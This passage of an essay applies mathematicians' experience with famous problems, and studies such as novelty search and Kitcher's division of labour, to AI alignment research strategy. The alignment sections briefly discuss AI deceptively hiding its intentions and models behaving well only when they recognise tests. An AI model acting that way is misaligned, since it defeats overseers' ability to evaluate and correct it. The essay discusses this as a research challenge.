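Some of the historical successes fit Pólya's description. An equation for one undecidable set would have been enough to answer Hilbert's tenth problem, but Davis conjectured that every listable set has such an equation, and this was later proved. Wiles needed a result about a single curve, and he got it by proving a theorem about all the allowed extensions of a representation. But Grothendieck's standard conjectures were also more general than the problem he wanted them for, and nobody has proved them.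 The paradox explains how generalising can help, but not which generalisation to try.

### When getting closer leads to a dead end

Another explanation comes from experiments with simulated robots. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) used an evolutionary algorithm, a program that repeatedly copies the best-scoring candidate solutions in a population with small random changes. Each candidate was a small neural network that steered a robot through a maze. The robot had six sensors that measured the distance to the nearest wall in different directions and four that showed roughly where the goal was.

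Each robot had a fixed time to move, after which the program scored it. In one version of the experiment, robots scored higher the closer they finished to the goal. In a second, they scored higher the further they finished from where other robots, past and present, had ended up. This second score measures novelty and doesn't depend on the goal. The program checked whether a robot had reached the goal only to determine when to stop the search. As a control, a third version randomly selected which networks to copy.

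| Maze | Runs solved, scoring closeness | Runs solved, scoring novelty | Runs solved, choosing at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not reported |

(A later passage in the paper gives 4 of 40 for closeness in the hard maze.) Even in the easier maze, the search for novelty needed only about a third as many trials as the search for closeness. The hard maze has dead ends that stop near the goal, while the real route first leads away from it. Robots stuck in a dead end scored well for closeness and took over the population, while any robot that set off along the real route scored badly and left few copies.

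A natural measure of progress on Fermat's Last Theorem was the number of exponents for which it had been proved, and Taniyama's and Shimura's work would have scored zero by that measure. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the more ambitious a goal is, the less a measure of closeness to it helps in choosing a direction.

One objection is that a small maze has few dead ends compared with research. A robot that keeps going somewhere new inside four walls will soon have tried all the wrong places. The last row of the table supports this objection. With two outer walls removed, robots could be novel by wandering off into empty space, and novelty search did not do significantly better than scoring by closeness. Research is open in a similar way, since anyone can keep proving new theorems that nobody needs.

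But the number of possible behaviours was only part of the difficulty. Lehman and Stanley also tried describing each robot by 200 points along its path instead of only its final position. Far more behaviours then counted as different, and novelty search still consistently solved the enclosed hard maze. Inside the walls, a robot had to learn to steer around obstacles to get anywhere new, and it needed the same skill to reach the goal, whereas outside them it could find new places without learning anything useful. Novelty search also did better with a simulated two-legged robot, which walked 4.0 metres on average after a search for novelty and 2.9 metres after a search for distance.

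Successful novelty searches in the hard maze needed about 35,000 trials on average, whereas a researcher may get to try a few dozen serious ideas in a career. The experiment is also better evidence against using a bad measure of progress than against having a goal. A person with a map of the maze would aim for the goal and still walk away from it wherever the path required it. Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is "better" than searching for an objective.

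This gives newcomers a reason not to judge a project by how much its results look like a solution. That applies at least as much to Bob, who kept working on debate because he got tangible results, as to anyone attacking the hard part.

### Solvers from other fields

People from another field may not share the assumptions that have left specialists stuck. In *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009) looked for this effect in 166 scientific problems that 26 firms had posted on InnoCentive, a website that offers prizes for solutions. In most cases the firm's own scientists had already tried and failed. The site had up to 80,000 registered scientists during the study, and 993 of them submitted solutions. The firms judged entries without knowing who had sent them, and counted 49 of the problems as solved.

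The researchers then asked the people who had submitted solutions to rate, from 1 to 7, how far the problem was from their own field. They received 320 usable replies covering 93 of the problems, including 39 replies from winners. Solvers who rated the problem as further from their own field were more likely to have won.

The effect was small. Each step on the scale increased the odds of winning by 3.3 per cent, with a standard error about half that size, and the result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded people who had worked in teams. The solvers also gave the ratings themselves, and the winners already knew they had won. A larger effect appeared for women, whom Jeppesen and Lakhani took to be further from the scientific establishment, but only seven of the winners in the survey were women.

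The firms also chose which problems to post. If a firm's chemists could solve a problem with the usual methods, the firm had no reason to offer a prize. The results may show only that outsiders have an advantage on problems where specialists are stuck. Specialists are usually stuck on famous open problems, but they may not be stuck on many of the problems in a young field.

The winning solvers also worked directly on the problem they were trying to solve. They had a two- or three-page statement of the problem and the criteria for success, and they spent 112 hours on it on average, while the other solvers spent 33. Nearly three-quarters of the winners said their entry relied at least partly on solutions that they or other people had already developed. In one example from the paper, a physicist used electromagnetism to solve a problem that a firm had thought of as chemistry. Similarly, Spielman's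 team applied its work on networks to the Kadison–Singer problem after Kalai pointed out the connection.

In cases like these, the detour looks quick partly because the solver has already made it for other reasons. The physicist already knew electromagnetism before seeing the firm's problem. So the study supports showing chemistry problems to physicists, but it gives a chemist little reason to retrain in physics in the hope that it helps.

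Jeppesen and Lakhani's historical example is Harrison, whose clock solved the problem of finding longitude at sea, although Isaac Newton had insisted that only astronomy could. The astronomers' method worked too, so outsiders can find a route that specialists have dismissed without the specialists' own route being wrong.

### Why not everyone should use the best method

Even when everyone agrees which approach is best, a community can still be mistaken to put all its people on it, as the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). He imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs of it, or they can guess and build models. Any one chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so every chemist uses them. But this particular structure can only be found by building models, so none of them has found it.

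In his simplest model, a method with n people working on it has this chance of success:

p(1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the highest chance the method could ever have, and k determines how quickly extra people help. The first few people make the most difference. Kitcher assumes, to keep the algebra short, that the two methods never both work. If there are N people altogether, the best number to put on the better method is

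(kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k

In an invented example with 50 chemists and k = 0.1, X-rays have at best a 50 per cent chance of working and models a 30 per cent chance. The formula assigns about 28 people to X-rays and 22 to models. If at most one method can work, this split gives a 74 per cent chance that somebody finds the structure, compared with just under 50 per cent if all 50 use X-rays. If the two methods could each work independently, the split would still give 61 per cent.

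The right choice for one chemist therefore depends on what the others are doing. Someone working alone should use X-rays. But if 49 people are already using them, a fiftieth who joins them adds only about 0.04 percentage points to the community's chance of success. Building models instead adds 2.9 points, about 80 times as much, even though models are the worse method. So a researcher can have good reason to try an approach without believing that it is the best one, or even that it will probably work.

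Ambition might produce nearly the right split without anyone planning it. If the chemists care only about winning a prize, and everyone on the successful method has an equal chance of it, some will leave the crowded method for the other. With the figures above, they would settle at 33 on X-rays and 17 on models, and the community's chance of success would be 73 per cent. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, gives a similar explanation of why scientists credit a discovery to whoever makes it first. He argues that the rule spreads effort efficiently among research programmes when a second success adds little to the first.

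These models don't always favour spreading out. Kitcher also considers methods that gain little from the first few people who work on them and improve quickly only once a critical mass has joined. If a community is too small to bring even one such method to its full potential, everyone should work on the better one. In a larger community it may be best to divide, but nobody gains by being the first to switch, because one person can achieve almost nothing alone. Kitcher suggests that laboratory heads can help, because their students switch with them. A newcomer who picks a neglected approach on principle, and has nobody to work with, may be in the same position as the first person to switch.

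His main historical example is Alexander du Toit, a geologist who kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s. At the time, geophysicists had what looked like rigorous proof that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces. Geologists were better off because a few people persisted, although hardly anyone then had good reason to expect them to be right.

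Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, reach a related conclusion by simulating scientists who follow others alongside mavericks who avoid ground that others have covered. In many kinds of research a mixture does best, because the mavericks stimulate the followers to produce more. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, points out that it is hard to move established scientists from one method to another, and concludes that training and recruitment matter a good deal. If so, newcomers influence how a field spreads its effort more than their experience would suggest, since they have less to give up by choosing a neglected approach.

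All of this assumes that people know roughly how likely each approach is to succeed. Kitcher admits that exact probabilities are an idealisation, and compares them with the rough judgements scientists make when they say too many people are using some method. Alignment researchers often disagree even about such rough judgements, so Soares and Christiano could both accept Kitcher's formula and put very different probabilities into it.

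### What a deadline does to the choice

A detour can be less likely than a direct attempt to have succeeded at first, but more likely later. Suppose, again with invented rates, that a direct attempt has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding each year, while building a general theory gives no chance of success for 15 years and a 20 per cent chance in each year after that. The chance that the direct attempt has succeeded after t years is 1 − 0.99ᵗ. For the theory, it is 1 − 0.8^(t − 15) once t is more than 15. The last column of the table also assumes that only one theory in five turns out to be relevant to the problem.

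| Years available | Direct attempt | Theory that is sure to bear on the problem | Theory with a one-in-five chance of bearing on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | 15% | 20% | 4% |
| 20 | 18% | 67% | 13% |
| 40 | 33% | over 99% | 20% |

If the theory is sure to be relevant, it overtakes the direct attempt just before year 16. Someone with only ten years still does better with a direct attempt, even though the theory is almost certain to succeed eventually. If the theory has only a one-in-five chance of being relevant, it never catches up. For someone with 40 years, the theory is worth choosing only if its chance of being relevant is at least about one in three.

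The Weil conjectures partly followed this pattern. Someone who needed only rationality, and needed it by 1960, would have been right to back Dwork's direct attack over Grothendieck's theory, even though the theory eventually achieved far more.

Nobody knows any of the inputs for a real unsolved problem. Hisano and Sornette's figure of 1 per cent a year for famous conjectures can't be used as the direct rate, because it combines every route and everyone who tried. Nobody can say in advance how long the preparation will take, how fast results will come afterwards, or whether the theory will apply to the problem. In alignment, people also disagree about the deadline. The length of the preparation matters most if the deadline is short, while the theory's relevance matters most if it is long.

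The calculation also assumes that nobody has begun the theory. If other people have already done ten of the 15 years of work, a newcomer who joins them has a 67 per cent chance of seeing success within ten years, compared with 10 per cent for the direct attempt. Wiles was in roughly this position in 1986, after number theorists had spent decades on elliptic curves and modular forms. But people building a theory usually can't tell how much of the preparation is left, as Grothendieck found with the standard conjectures.

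## What did the solvers of famous problems advise beginners to do?

Most of the solvers advised beginners to spend most of their time on problems they could expect to solve, while keeping a great one in mind. Andrew Wiles's career looks like a model of this. He gave up Fermat's Last Theorem when he became a research student, and his supervisor, John Coates, set him to work on elliptic curves. Ten years later, these turned out to be the way to approach the theorem, though neither man had planned for that.

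### Coates and the coincidence

In his early teens Wiles tried to prove the theorem as Fermat might have. He says in NOVA's interview *Solving Fermat* that he thought Fermat wouldn't have known much more mathematics than he did. At university he studied the methods of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries and still made no progress. He arrived in Cambridge in 1974 and spent a year on general study. According to MacTutor's *Andrew John Wiles*, Coates came in the summer of 1975 and became his supervisor. Wiles told Raussen that he then realised he had to stop working on Fermat, because it took too much time and even very distinguished mathematicians had failed to solve it.

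Coates proposed that Wiles work on the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture. For any elliptic curve, one can combine the number of solutions modulo each prime into a single function. Roughly, the conjecture is that the curve has infinitely many rational solutions exactly when this function is zero at a particular point. Other people had checked individual curves numerically. Coates and Wiles proved one direction for an infinite family, the curves with an extra kind of symmetry called complex multiplication. MacTutor's *John Henry Coates* calls their 1977 paper a landmark that brought many new methods to the subject. So the work would have been a success even if nobody had ever connected elliptic curves with Fermat's Last Theorem.

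They had applied Iwasawa theory, the study of infinite towers of number systems. Wiles then went to Harvard, learned about modular forms, and with Barry Mazur proved the main conjecture of Iwasawa theory over the rational numbers. When he heard about Ribet's theorem in 1986, he already knew both subjects that the modularity conjecture connects. Iwasawa theory gave him a starting point, though he says it took him a while to see how. In a short autobiography for the Shaw Prize (2005), he says that after five years he reduced the problem to a question of exactly the type he had studied at Harvard and in his first years at Princeton.

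Frey suggested the link about ten years after Coates chose the topic, and Wiles calls it "a wonderful coincidence". When the interviewers asked Wiles whether he had told Coates of his interest in Fermat, he said, "Perhaps I did. I don't remember." The narrator of NOVA's *The Proof* (1997) says that Coates encouraged Wiles to forget his childhood dream and do more mainstream mathematics, but neither man says so in the film. Coates does say there that he hadn't expected to see a proof of the modularity conjecture in his lifetime.

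Coates also helped later, with mixed results. In 1991 he told Wiles about a new paper by Matthias Flach, another of his students, and Wiles dropped his approach through Iwasawa theory to extend Flach's method. That extension was the part of the proof that failed in 1993, and Wiles repaired it by going back to his Iwasawa theory approach.

All this is good evidence that Coates put a gifted student into a rich part of mathematics, but weaker evidence that such training leads people to solve famous problems. Other number theorists had a similar background in 1986, and Ribet says in the film that he didn't think about trying to prove the conjecture.

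Some students solve a feasible thesis problem and still finish with very little to build on. Dusa McDuff, who later became a leading geometer, wrote a successful thesis on von Neumann algebras, the subject of Connes's embedding problem, but then could see no way forward in that field. In Moscow, Israel Gelfand gave her a paper on the cohomology of the Lie algebra of vector fields on a manifold, and she did not know what any of those four things was. She tells the story in *Advice to a Young Mathematician*, a set of short essays by her, Michael Atiyah, Béla Bollobás, Alain Connes and Peter Sarnak in the *Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, a reference book.

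### Wiles's rule about structure

At a meeting with young researchers in Heidelberg in 2016, someone asked Wiles how to start on a problem such as proving that there are infinitely many perfect numbers. (A perfect number is the sum of its smaller divisors, like 6 = 1 + 2 + 3.) The blog Math with Bad Drawings reports that he advised against that problem. He told the audience to choose a problem that appealed to them, "but pick one that has some structure", so that they would prove other things even if they failed to solve it. He called it irresponsible to pick a problem that still has no more structure after two thousand years.

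Structure here means connections to other mathematics that people care about. Others can use a proof of modularity for a new family of curves, whereas a partial result about perfect numbers mostly interests people who study perfect numbers. Wiles exaggerated slightly, because Euler proved in the eighteenth century that every even perfect number comes from a prime that is one less than a power of 2, as 6 comes from 3 and 28 comes from 7. But this mainly replaces the question with another that nobody can answer, whether there are infinitely many such primes.

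By this rule, Fermat's Last Theorem was an irresponsible choice in 1975 and a responsible one in 1986, although the equation was the same. Wiles told NOVA that Ribet's result had made his childhood dream "a respectable thing to work on". It had become respectable because Frey, Serre and Ribet thought about Fermat's problem during the years when Wiles was leaving it alone. A problem without structure can gain some only if somebody thinks about it, so the rule works for one person partly because others don't follow it. (Frey and Ribet took little risk themselves, since their work was also about elliptic curves.)

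Wiles suggests an area to his students, and they settle on a problem together once the student knows enough to see what the right question is. He thinks that choosing problems is the hardest thing for a student to learn, and that solving an assigned problem doesn't teach it. Atiyah and Bollobás also want students to find their own problems, though Bollobás thinks the supervisor should judge whether a problem is worth the effort.

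### Small problems first

Terence Tao, on his web page *On requests for career advice*, warns students against becoming obsessed too early with a single big problem or big theory. He accepts that such obsession has solved several major problems, but says it has worked out well only for people who already had a record of significant papers in the area and a secure job. He advises everyone else to keep the big problems in mind, "tinker with them occasionally", and spend most of their time on easier ones. Wiles met both conditions in 1986, when he was a professor at Princeton and had published major theorems with Coates and Mazur.

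The warning applies to building theories as well as to attacking famous problems directly. Tao is wary of a beginner's grand theory if it has no definite and striking application yet, and many theories have none in their first years. Grothendieck could risk publishing his general account of cohomology in 1957 because he had already made his name with work on topological vector spaces. Tao gives no more support to a student who wants to spend five years on foundations than to one who wants to spend five years on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how the primes are distributed.

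Tao argues that people almost never solve a famous problem from scratch. They first work on simpler model problems, which teach them techniques and show them which approaches cannot succeed. In *Does One Have to be a Genius to Do Maths?*, Tao (2007) invites readers to check this against the early publications of today's great mathematicians. When a researcher or the whole field isn't ready for a problem, Tao thinks it is often best to set it aside, build up skill on related problems and come back in a couple of years, though Wiles took eleven.

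Atiyah comes closest to recommending indirect attacks. He writes that his own approach has been "to try to avoid the direct onslaught" by connecting a problem with ideas and techniques from different fields. But he thinks a student needs a definite problem to work on, because struggling with it shows which available theories are useful. He thinks a theory isn't worth having if it never solves concrete and interesting problems. He also recommends working through special cases to find where the essential difficulty lies, which is close to Wentworth's advice to look for the hard part.

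Sarnak, a number theorist who was one of the first people Wiles told about his proof, advises students to keep a range of problems at hand, from ones just hard enough to be satisfying to central unsolved problems, which they should attack on and off over time and from different points of view. Bollobás similarly recommends having one "dream" you can't reasonably expect to solve, alongside worthwhile problems you have a good chance of solving. He warns that aiming too high all the time can lead to long barren periods, which are best avoided at the start of a career.

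Tao, Sarnak and Bollobás all want beginners to keep a great problem in mind but limit the time they spend on it.

### The case for starting early

J. E. Littlewood, a leading analyst of the early twentieth century, seems to have started beginners on a great problem. In a story that Atiyah repeats, Littlewood gave each of his research students a disguised version of the Riemann hypothesis and told them what it was only after six months, because he thought they would lack the confidence to attack it if they knew how famous it was. None of them proved it, but Atiyah says they became "resilient and battle-hardened". Disguising a problem can also put students off. In 1993 Wiles checked part of his proof by presenting it in a Princeton lecture course that never mentioned Fermat. The graduate students drifted away within weeks. Nick Katz, who knew the course's purpose, says in the film that it is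 almost impossible to follow such material without knowing what it is for.

Connes says the creative phase of research requires, in a sense, protecting one's ignorance, because there will always be endless reasons not to look at a problem that many others have failed to solve. This is a reason to attack hard problems, and it applies especially to the young. Tao advises almost the reverse. He recommends learning the limits of your tools and the theorems that rule out whole strategies, so that you don't waste time on a doomed one. Bollobás suggests a compromise, thinking hard about the problem first and reading about the failed attempts once you are stuck. He also points out that beginners will probably never have as much time for research again. That seems a reason not to postpone the hardest problems, although he doesn't draw that conclusion.

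Wiles told NOVA, "Always try the problem that matters most to you," and added that however impenetrable a problem seems, you can never solve it if you don't try. This is hard to reconcile with what he said in Heidelberg. Richard Hamming, after whom Wentworth's "Hamming problems" are named, was more cautious than people sometimes remember. In a 1986 talk, he said that a problem is important only if you have a reasonable way to attack it, and he excluded time travel and antigravity for that reason.

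William Thurston offers a different defence of great problems in an answer that the American Mathematical Society reprinted alongside Tao's essay. He thinks Fermat's Last Theorem and the Poincaré conjecture matter less for their statements than for the mathematics people developed in response to them. On that view, a failed attempt can still be worthwhile. But Thurston is describing what mathematics gained over many decades, and most individual attempts contributed little.

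Some beginners have succeeded. Niels Henrik Abel was 21 when he proved that no general formula using arithmetic and roots solves equations of degree five, a question that had been open for almost 300 years. He had earlier believed, mistakenly, that he could find such a formula. Matiyasevich was 22 when he completed the solution to Hilbert's tenth problem. These cases are hard to reconcile with Tao's claim about who succeeds. But Abel's career also supports the case for indirect work. At 21 he also stated three results about Fermat's equation, which Raussen and his fellow interviewer, Christian Skau, regard as a mere curiosity. His work on elliptic functions, which he did not know had any connection to arithmetic, later became relevant to the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

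### Advice from people who succeeded

Mathematicians who spend ten years on the Riemann hypothesis and then leave the subject are rarely asked to write advice for beginners. The people who do give advice tend to generalise from what worked for them, and they contradict each other. For example, Wiles told his Heidelberg audience that it is much easier to prove something if you believe it is true, while Sarnak knows of cases where someone made no progress on a widely believed conjecture until they seriously doubted it. Doubt would have served some specialists better on the Kadison–Singer problem, because they were convinced that the answer was no and it turned out to be yes.

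Failures of cautious advice are also harder to notice than failures of ambition. Someone who spends a whole career on feasible problems and never moves on to a great one may publish a lot and look successful. Tao gives a test for starting on a big problem too early, but none for waiting too long.

Much of the advice is meant to protect the student. Tao's condition that the researcher have a secure job has little to do with whether a problem is ripe, and he recommends easier problems partly because they build credibility. This advice is kind and sensible, but what is best for each student may not be best for the field. Suppose 200 students each have a 1 in 200 chance of solving a great problem if they give it their first ten years. No supervisor should recommend those odds to a student, but if the attempts were independent, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeded, though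 nearly all the other students might have little to show for their work. Soares was considering the field as a whole when he wished for a hundred fairly uncorrelated attempts at alignment.

Tao's advice also requires a supply of good problems that beginners can solve, and he now worries about that supply. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted in September 2026, Tao writes that people are mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion", and that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now trigger a massive AI-powered effort to solve it. Beginners can still practise on problems that are already solved, which Bollobás recommends anyway to sharpen their inventiveness, but this will not earn them the credibility that Tao wants them to build.

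Wiles's rule depends on partial results staying useful. They do in mathematics, where a lemma from a failed attempt is still true and anyone can use it. In any field, researchers keep the skills they gain from a failed project, but the project helps others only if they can build on its results. Wentworth complains that alignment research mostly doesn't build on earlier work in the field. If he is right, a newcomer who follows Wiles's rule may learn from a failed project without helping anyone else.

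## Is alignment like the problems that were solved indirectly?

Alignment is less suited to a long indirect approach than most of the problems that mathematicians solved that way. Those mathematicians usually had an agreed statement of the problem, a reliable way to check a proof, and no deadline. Alignment researchers disagree about what they have to solve, can't fully test an answer before it matters, study systems that keep changing, and may have only a few years. Some are building general theories anyway, and one group now has a target almost as definite as a mathematical conjecture.

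### What would count as a solution?

Fermat's claim fits on one line, and mathematicians agree on what it means. By contrast, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, describes two problems that make alignment hard in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). People have to oversee systems smarter than they are, and they have to ensure that a system behaves well for the right reasons, so that it also behaves well where nobody can check. Soares's sharp left turn is a third problem that overlaps with these two.

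The lack of an agreed statement of the alignment problem is especially awkward for people trying to build a theory. Grothendieck knew from Weil's strategy which properties his new cohomology needed, but no comparable list exists for a theory of alignment. Still, Taniyama's first version of the modularity conjecture was also vague, and making it precise was part of the achievement.

Checking is also harder in alignment. A referee found the gap in Wiles's first proof within about two months. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. For some research, they only need to see whether a number went up. In what he calls normal science, which includes mathematics, they can run experiments or check the steps of an argument. In conceptual research, they mostly have to think about it, and people have a much poorer record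 of reaching agreement that way. Carlsmith counts a lot of alignment research as normal science, but a theory of alignment is usually part normal science and part conceptual research. Anyone with the training can check a theorem about idealised agents, but the claim that it applies to a trained network is conceptual.

Alignment also lacks a final test like AlphaFold 2's, which was to predict structures that experimenters had already worked out. Hubinger argues that people can still judge current models by reading what they did, so success in overseeing these models is weak evidence about overseeing systems whose work is too complex for people to follow.

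### Results that expire and results that never apply

An alignment technique can stop working, unlike a lemma from a failed proof. Paul Christiano, executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), guesses in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that existing methods have a 20 to 30 per cent chance of breaking down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He thinks they could well fail together, because many of them rely on the same assumptions about how training shapes a model. Theorems about agents will remain true, but they may never describe anything that people build.

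This would matter less if the systems did not change. The curve y² = x³ + x + 1 has nine points modulo 5, as it did in 1949, but a language model's successor may behave differently for reasons that nobody predicted. Hubinger gives an argument for expecting this. He thinks of training as selecting among the characters that a model can portray. A weak model portrays a superintelligence badly, so training favours simpler characters, such as the robots of fiction, whose misbehaviour is easy to spot. A stronger model can portray a superintelligence convincingly, and a misaligned superintelligence would hide its intentions better.

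Christiano expects less change. He says that his 2016 description of advanced AI fits the systems of 2026 well, and that the changes still to come before broadly superhuman AI will probably be smaller than those of the past decade. If he is right, theories about today's networks have a good chance of staying relevant. Otherwise, researchers could put a lot of work into a theory of the wrong object, as Kelvin and Tait did.

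### How much time is there?

A solution to alignment would be worth much less if it arrived after an uncontrollable AI system did, whereas Wiles could have taken another ten years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem without making the proof any less valuable.

Forecasts of when such systems might arrive differ by decades. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that its expert panel gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. The panel used a demanding definition, and the date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. MIRI (2024) polled most of its researchers in late 2023 and got a median of nine years, or about 2032, though one researcher said 52 years. The two groups used different definitions, which may explain some of the gap.

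In the earlier invented example, a theory needed 15 years of preparation before it had any chance of success. Starting in 2026, that is far too long for someone who expects AGI in 2032, but not for someone who expects it in 2050. Even someone whose median estimate is 2050 should allow for AGI arriving much earlier, and some of the field's effort should produce results in time for that.

Governments might delay AI to give researchers more time, and MIRI now works toward this. Christiano thinks the delay would probably be months or years, not decades, and that it probably wouldn't reach four years even after dramatic evidence of danger. By comparison, the directed basic research that Project Hindsight studied took a median of nine years to be used in a weapon.

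### Agent foundations

MIRI made agent foundations its main focus in 2013. It aimed to describe mathematically how an ideal agent should make decisions, reason about facts it has not had time to work out, and trust a more capable successor.

Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner sees every logical consequence of what it knows, so it would have to know at once whether the trillionth digit of π is even. A real reasoner would give this a probability of 50 per cent until it had done the calculation. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published an algorithm that assigns sensible probabilities to such statements and improves them over time. "Sensible" here means that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits by betting against the algorithm's probabilities while risking only a limited amount. The algorithm is far too slow to use, but it shows that this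 standard can be met.

Researchers approach the hard part through questions like Soares's diamond example. To keep a system aimed at diamonds as its abilities grow, one would want to know what it means for the system to have that goal and keep it. One MIRI employee, in a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, called the agent foundations work "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. Critics complain that the work still doesn't connect idealised agents to real systems. Both can be right, because a theory can improve how people discuss a problem for years without giving them anything to build.

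MIRI's later history does not show that the theory was wrong, though people often cite it as a verdict on this research. In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort to a different, engineering-heavy programme, and this was the work Soares described in 2020 as having "largely failed". In 2023 MIRI's leaders turned to policy because they thought it very unlikely that the field would solve alignment in time, and because the public had been more receptive to warnings than they expected. In its June newsletter, MIRI (2024) announced that it was parting ways with the agent foundations team. A staff member explained that the leadership lacked enough hope in the research to keep supporting it, but personally thought that its existence did more good than harm. The leaders' decision is evidence about what MIRI thought it could finish in time.

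Some of the work continued elsewhere with little funding. *Understanding Trust Project Update* describes progress in 2025 and a hope that researchers might soon be able to formally define agency, alignment and corrigibility (roughly, a system's willingness to let people correct it).

A commenter on MIRI's strategy update thought the organisation had given up too early. The commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original lines of attack on alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Conceptual progress can also be hard to see until it is complete. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the ideas of special relativity but kept the idea of absolute rest, which Einstein gave up. The small number of attempts is a good reason not to conclude that the approach has failed. Einstein's example is a weaker reason, because it leaves out people who spent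 ten years on new concepts that led nowhere.

### Singular learning theory

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which uses algebraic geometry to study how networks learn. Its central quantity, the *local learning coefficient* λ, measures how tightly the training data pin down a network's parameters. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the *loss*, a measure of error. The set of parameter settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum shrinks in volume as ε gets smaller, roughly in proportion to ε raised to the power λ. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) calls λ a measure of the solution's effective dimension.

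Suppose a model has only two parameters, a and b, each between −1 and 1.

| Loss | Area with loss below 0.01 | Area with loss below 0.0001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | 0.031 | 0.00031 | 1 |
| a² | 0.4 | 0.04 | 1/2 |

In the top row, the data determine both parameters, and λ is half the number of parameters. In the bottom row, b makes no difference, so a larger area has nearly the same loss, and λ is smaller.

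The geometry is needed when the best settings form a more complicated shape. If the loss is (ab)², they lie on two crossing lines, a = 0 and b = 0, and the usual statistical formulas fail at the crossing. Large networks have many such singular points. Watanabe dealt with them using a theorem Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964, which shows how to replace a singular space with a smooth one. Hironaka's contribution counts as a by-product because he was not thinking about learning machines, while Watanabe's use of the theorem counts as transfer.

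The theory could address the hard part because two networks can perform equally well in training and still work differently inside. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, reports that the local learning coefficient can reveal differences in complexity between models with similar training losses. Researchers can also measure the coefficient automatically throughout training, and they hope that a change in the geometry will show when a new mechanism forms.

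By 2026 they had a quantity that they could measure and were trying to connect to known mechanisms in models with billions of parameters. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability* is frank about the main difficulties. The measurement cannot say which computation has changed, and an ordinary language model comes with no independently identified mechanism to compare it with. An honest model and a deceptive one could also be equally complex. (One of the projects that Wentworth described with approval in 2022, on modular networks and broad peaks, asked a closely related question.)

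### ARC's search for explanations

ARC's theorists want to predict what a network will do without relying on examples of its behaviour. We learn little about a disaster that occurs once in a trillion inputs by testing a model on a million, and a model that recognises tests can behave well in all of them. Mike Winer's rule in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles what you have seen.

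A single artificial neuron illustrates the alternative. Suppose it multiplies its two inputs by 3 and 4, adds the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The inputs are independent and follow a standard bell curve. The sum also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, and a formula gives the neuron's average output as 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Estimating this average from random inputs would take about 85,000 of them for a typical error of 0.01.

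The sums in later layers of a network no longer follow an exact bell curve. ARC's algorithm corrects for this by passing further statistics from each layer to the next. For one simple kind of network with random parameters, the algorithm now estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling does. More generally, ARC conjectures that every network design has a method of this kind that does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that design. This conjecture is called the matching sampling principle.

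But developers use trained networks, whose parameters are far from random, so these default estimates will often be wrong. ARC holds that whenever this happens, there must be a reason. Mathematicians take a similar view of twin primes. A simple estimate suggests that there are infinitely many, and if there turned out to be finitely many, mathematicians would look for an explanation. ARC hopes to detect structure as training adds it to a network and include that structure in the estimate. It would then calculate how likely the model is to do something catastrophic, and train the model until that probability is low enough.

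Only the part about random networks is working so far. Winer says ARC doesn't yet have one non-trivial example of learned structure that it fully understands, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". ARC has spent very little time on realistic data and has largely left aside the question of what the AI should be aligned to, which Winer considers the most neglected part of the plan.

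Christiano divides the plan into two bets. He thinks it very likely that everything a computer program does has a good explanation. He gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour was. He puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 per cent, and thinks that if it fails, there is a significant chance it will know within 6 to 12 months. Few people who build theories offer such a test. He also calls the work a head-on attack on the core difficulties. Its aim is direct, but its method is indirect, since most of what ARC has produced concerns networks that nobody would deploy.

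ARC's other attraction is that outsiders can help. Winer says ARC can ask one academic to extend the method to a new network design and another to try it on a system from physics. In 2026 ARC also launched a public contest to improve its estimates. The UK AI Security Institute is making a broader bet on transfer through its Alignment Project, which funds researchers from fields such as complexity theory and game theory to work on alignment. The Kadison–Singer problem suggests that funding outsiders is not enough. Spielman's team could help because specialists had already turned the problem into one about vectors. ARC has done similar preparation for random networks, but Winer says the questions about realistic data still need too much background to hand over.

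### The comparison with P versus NP

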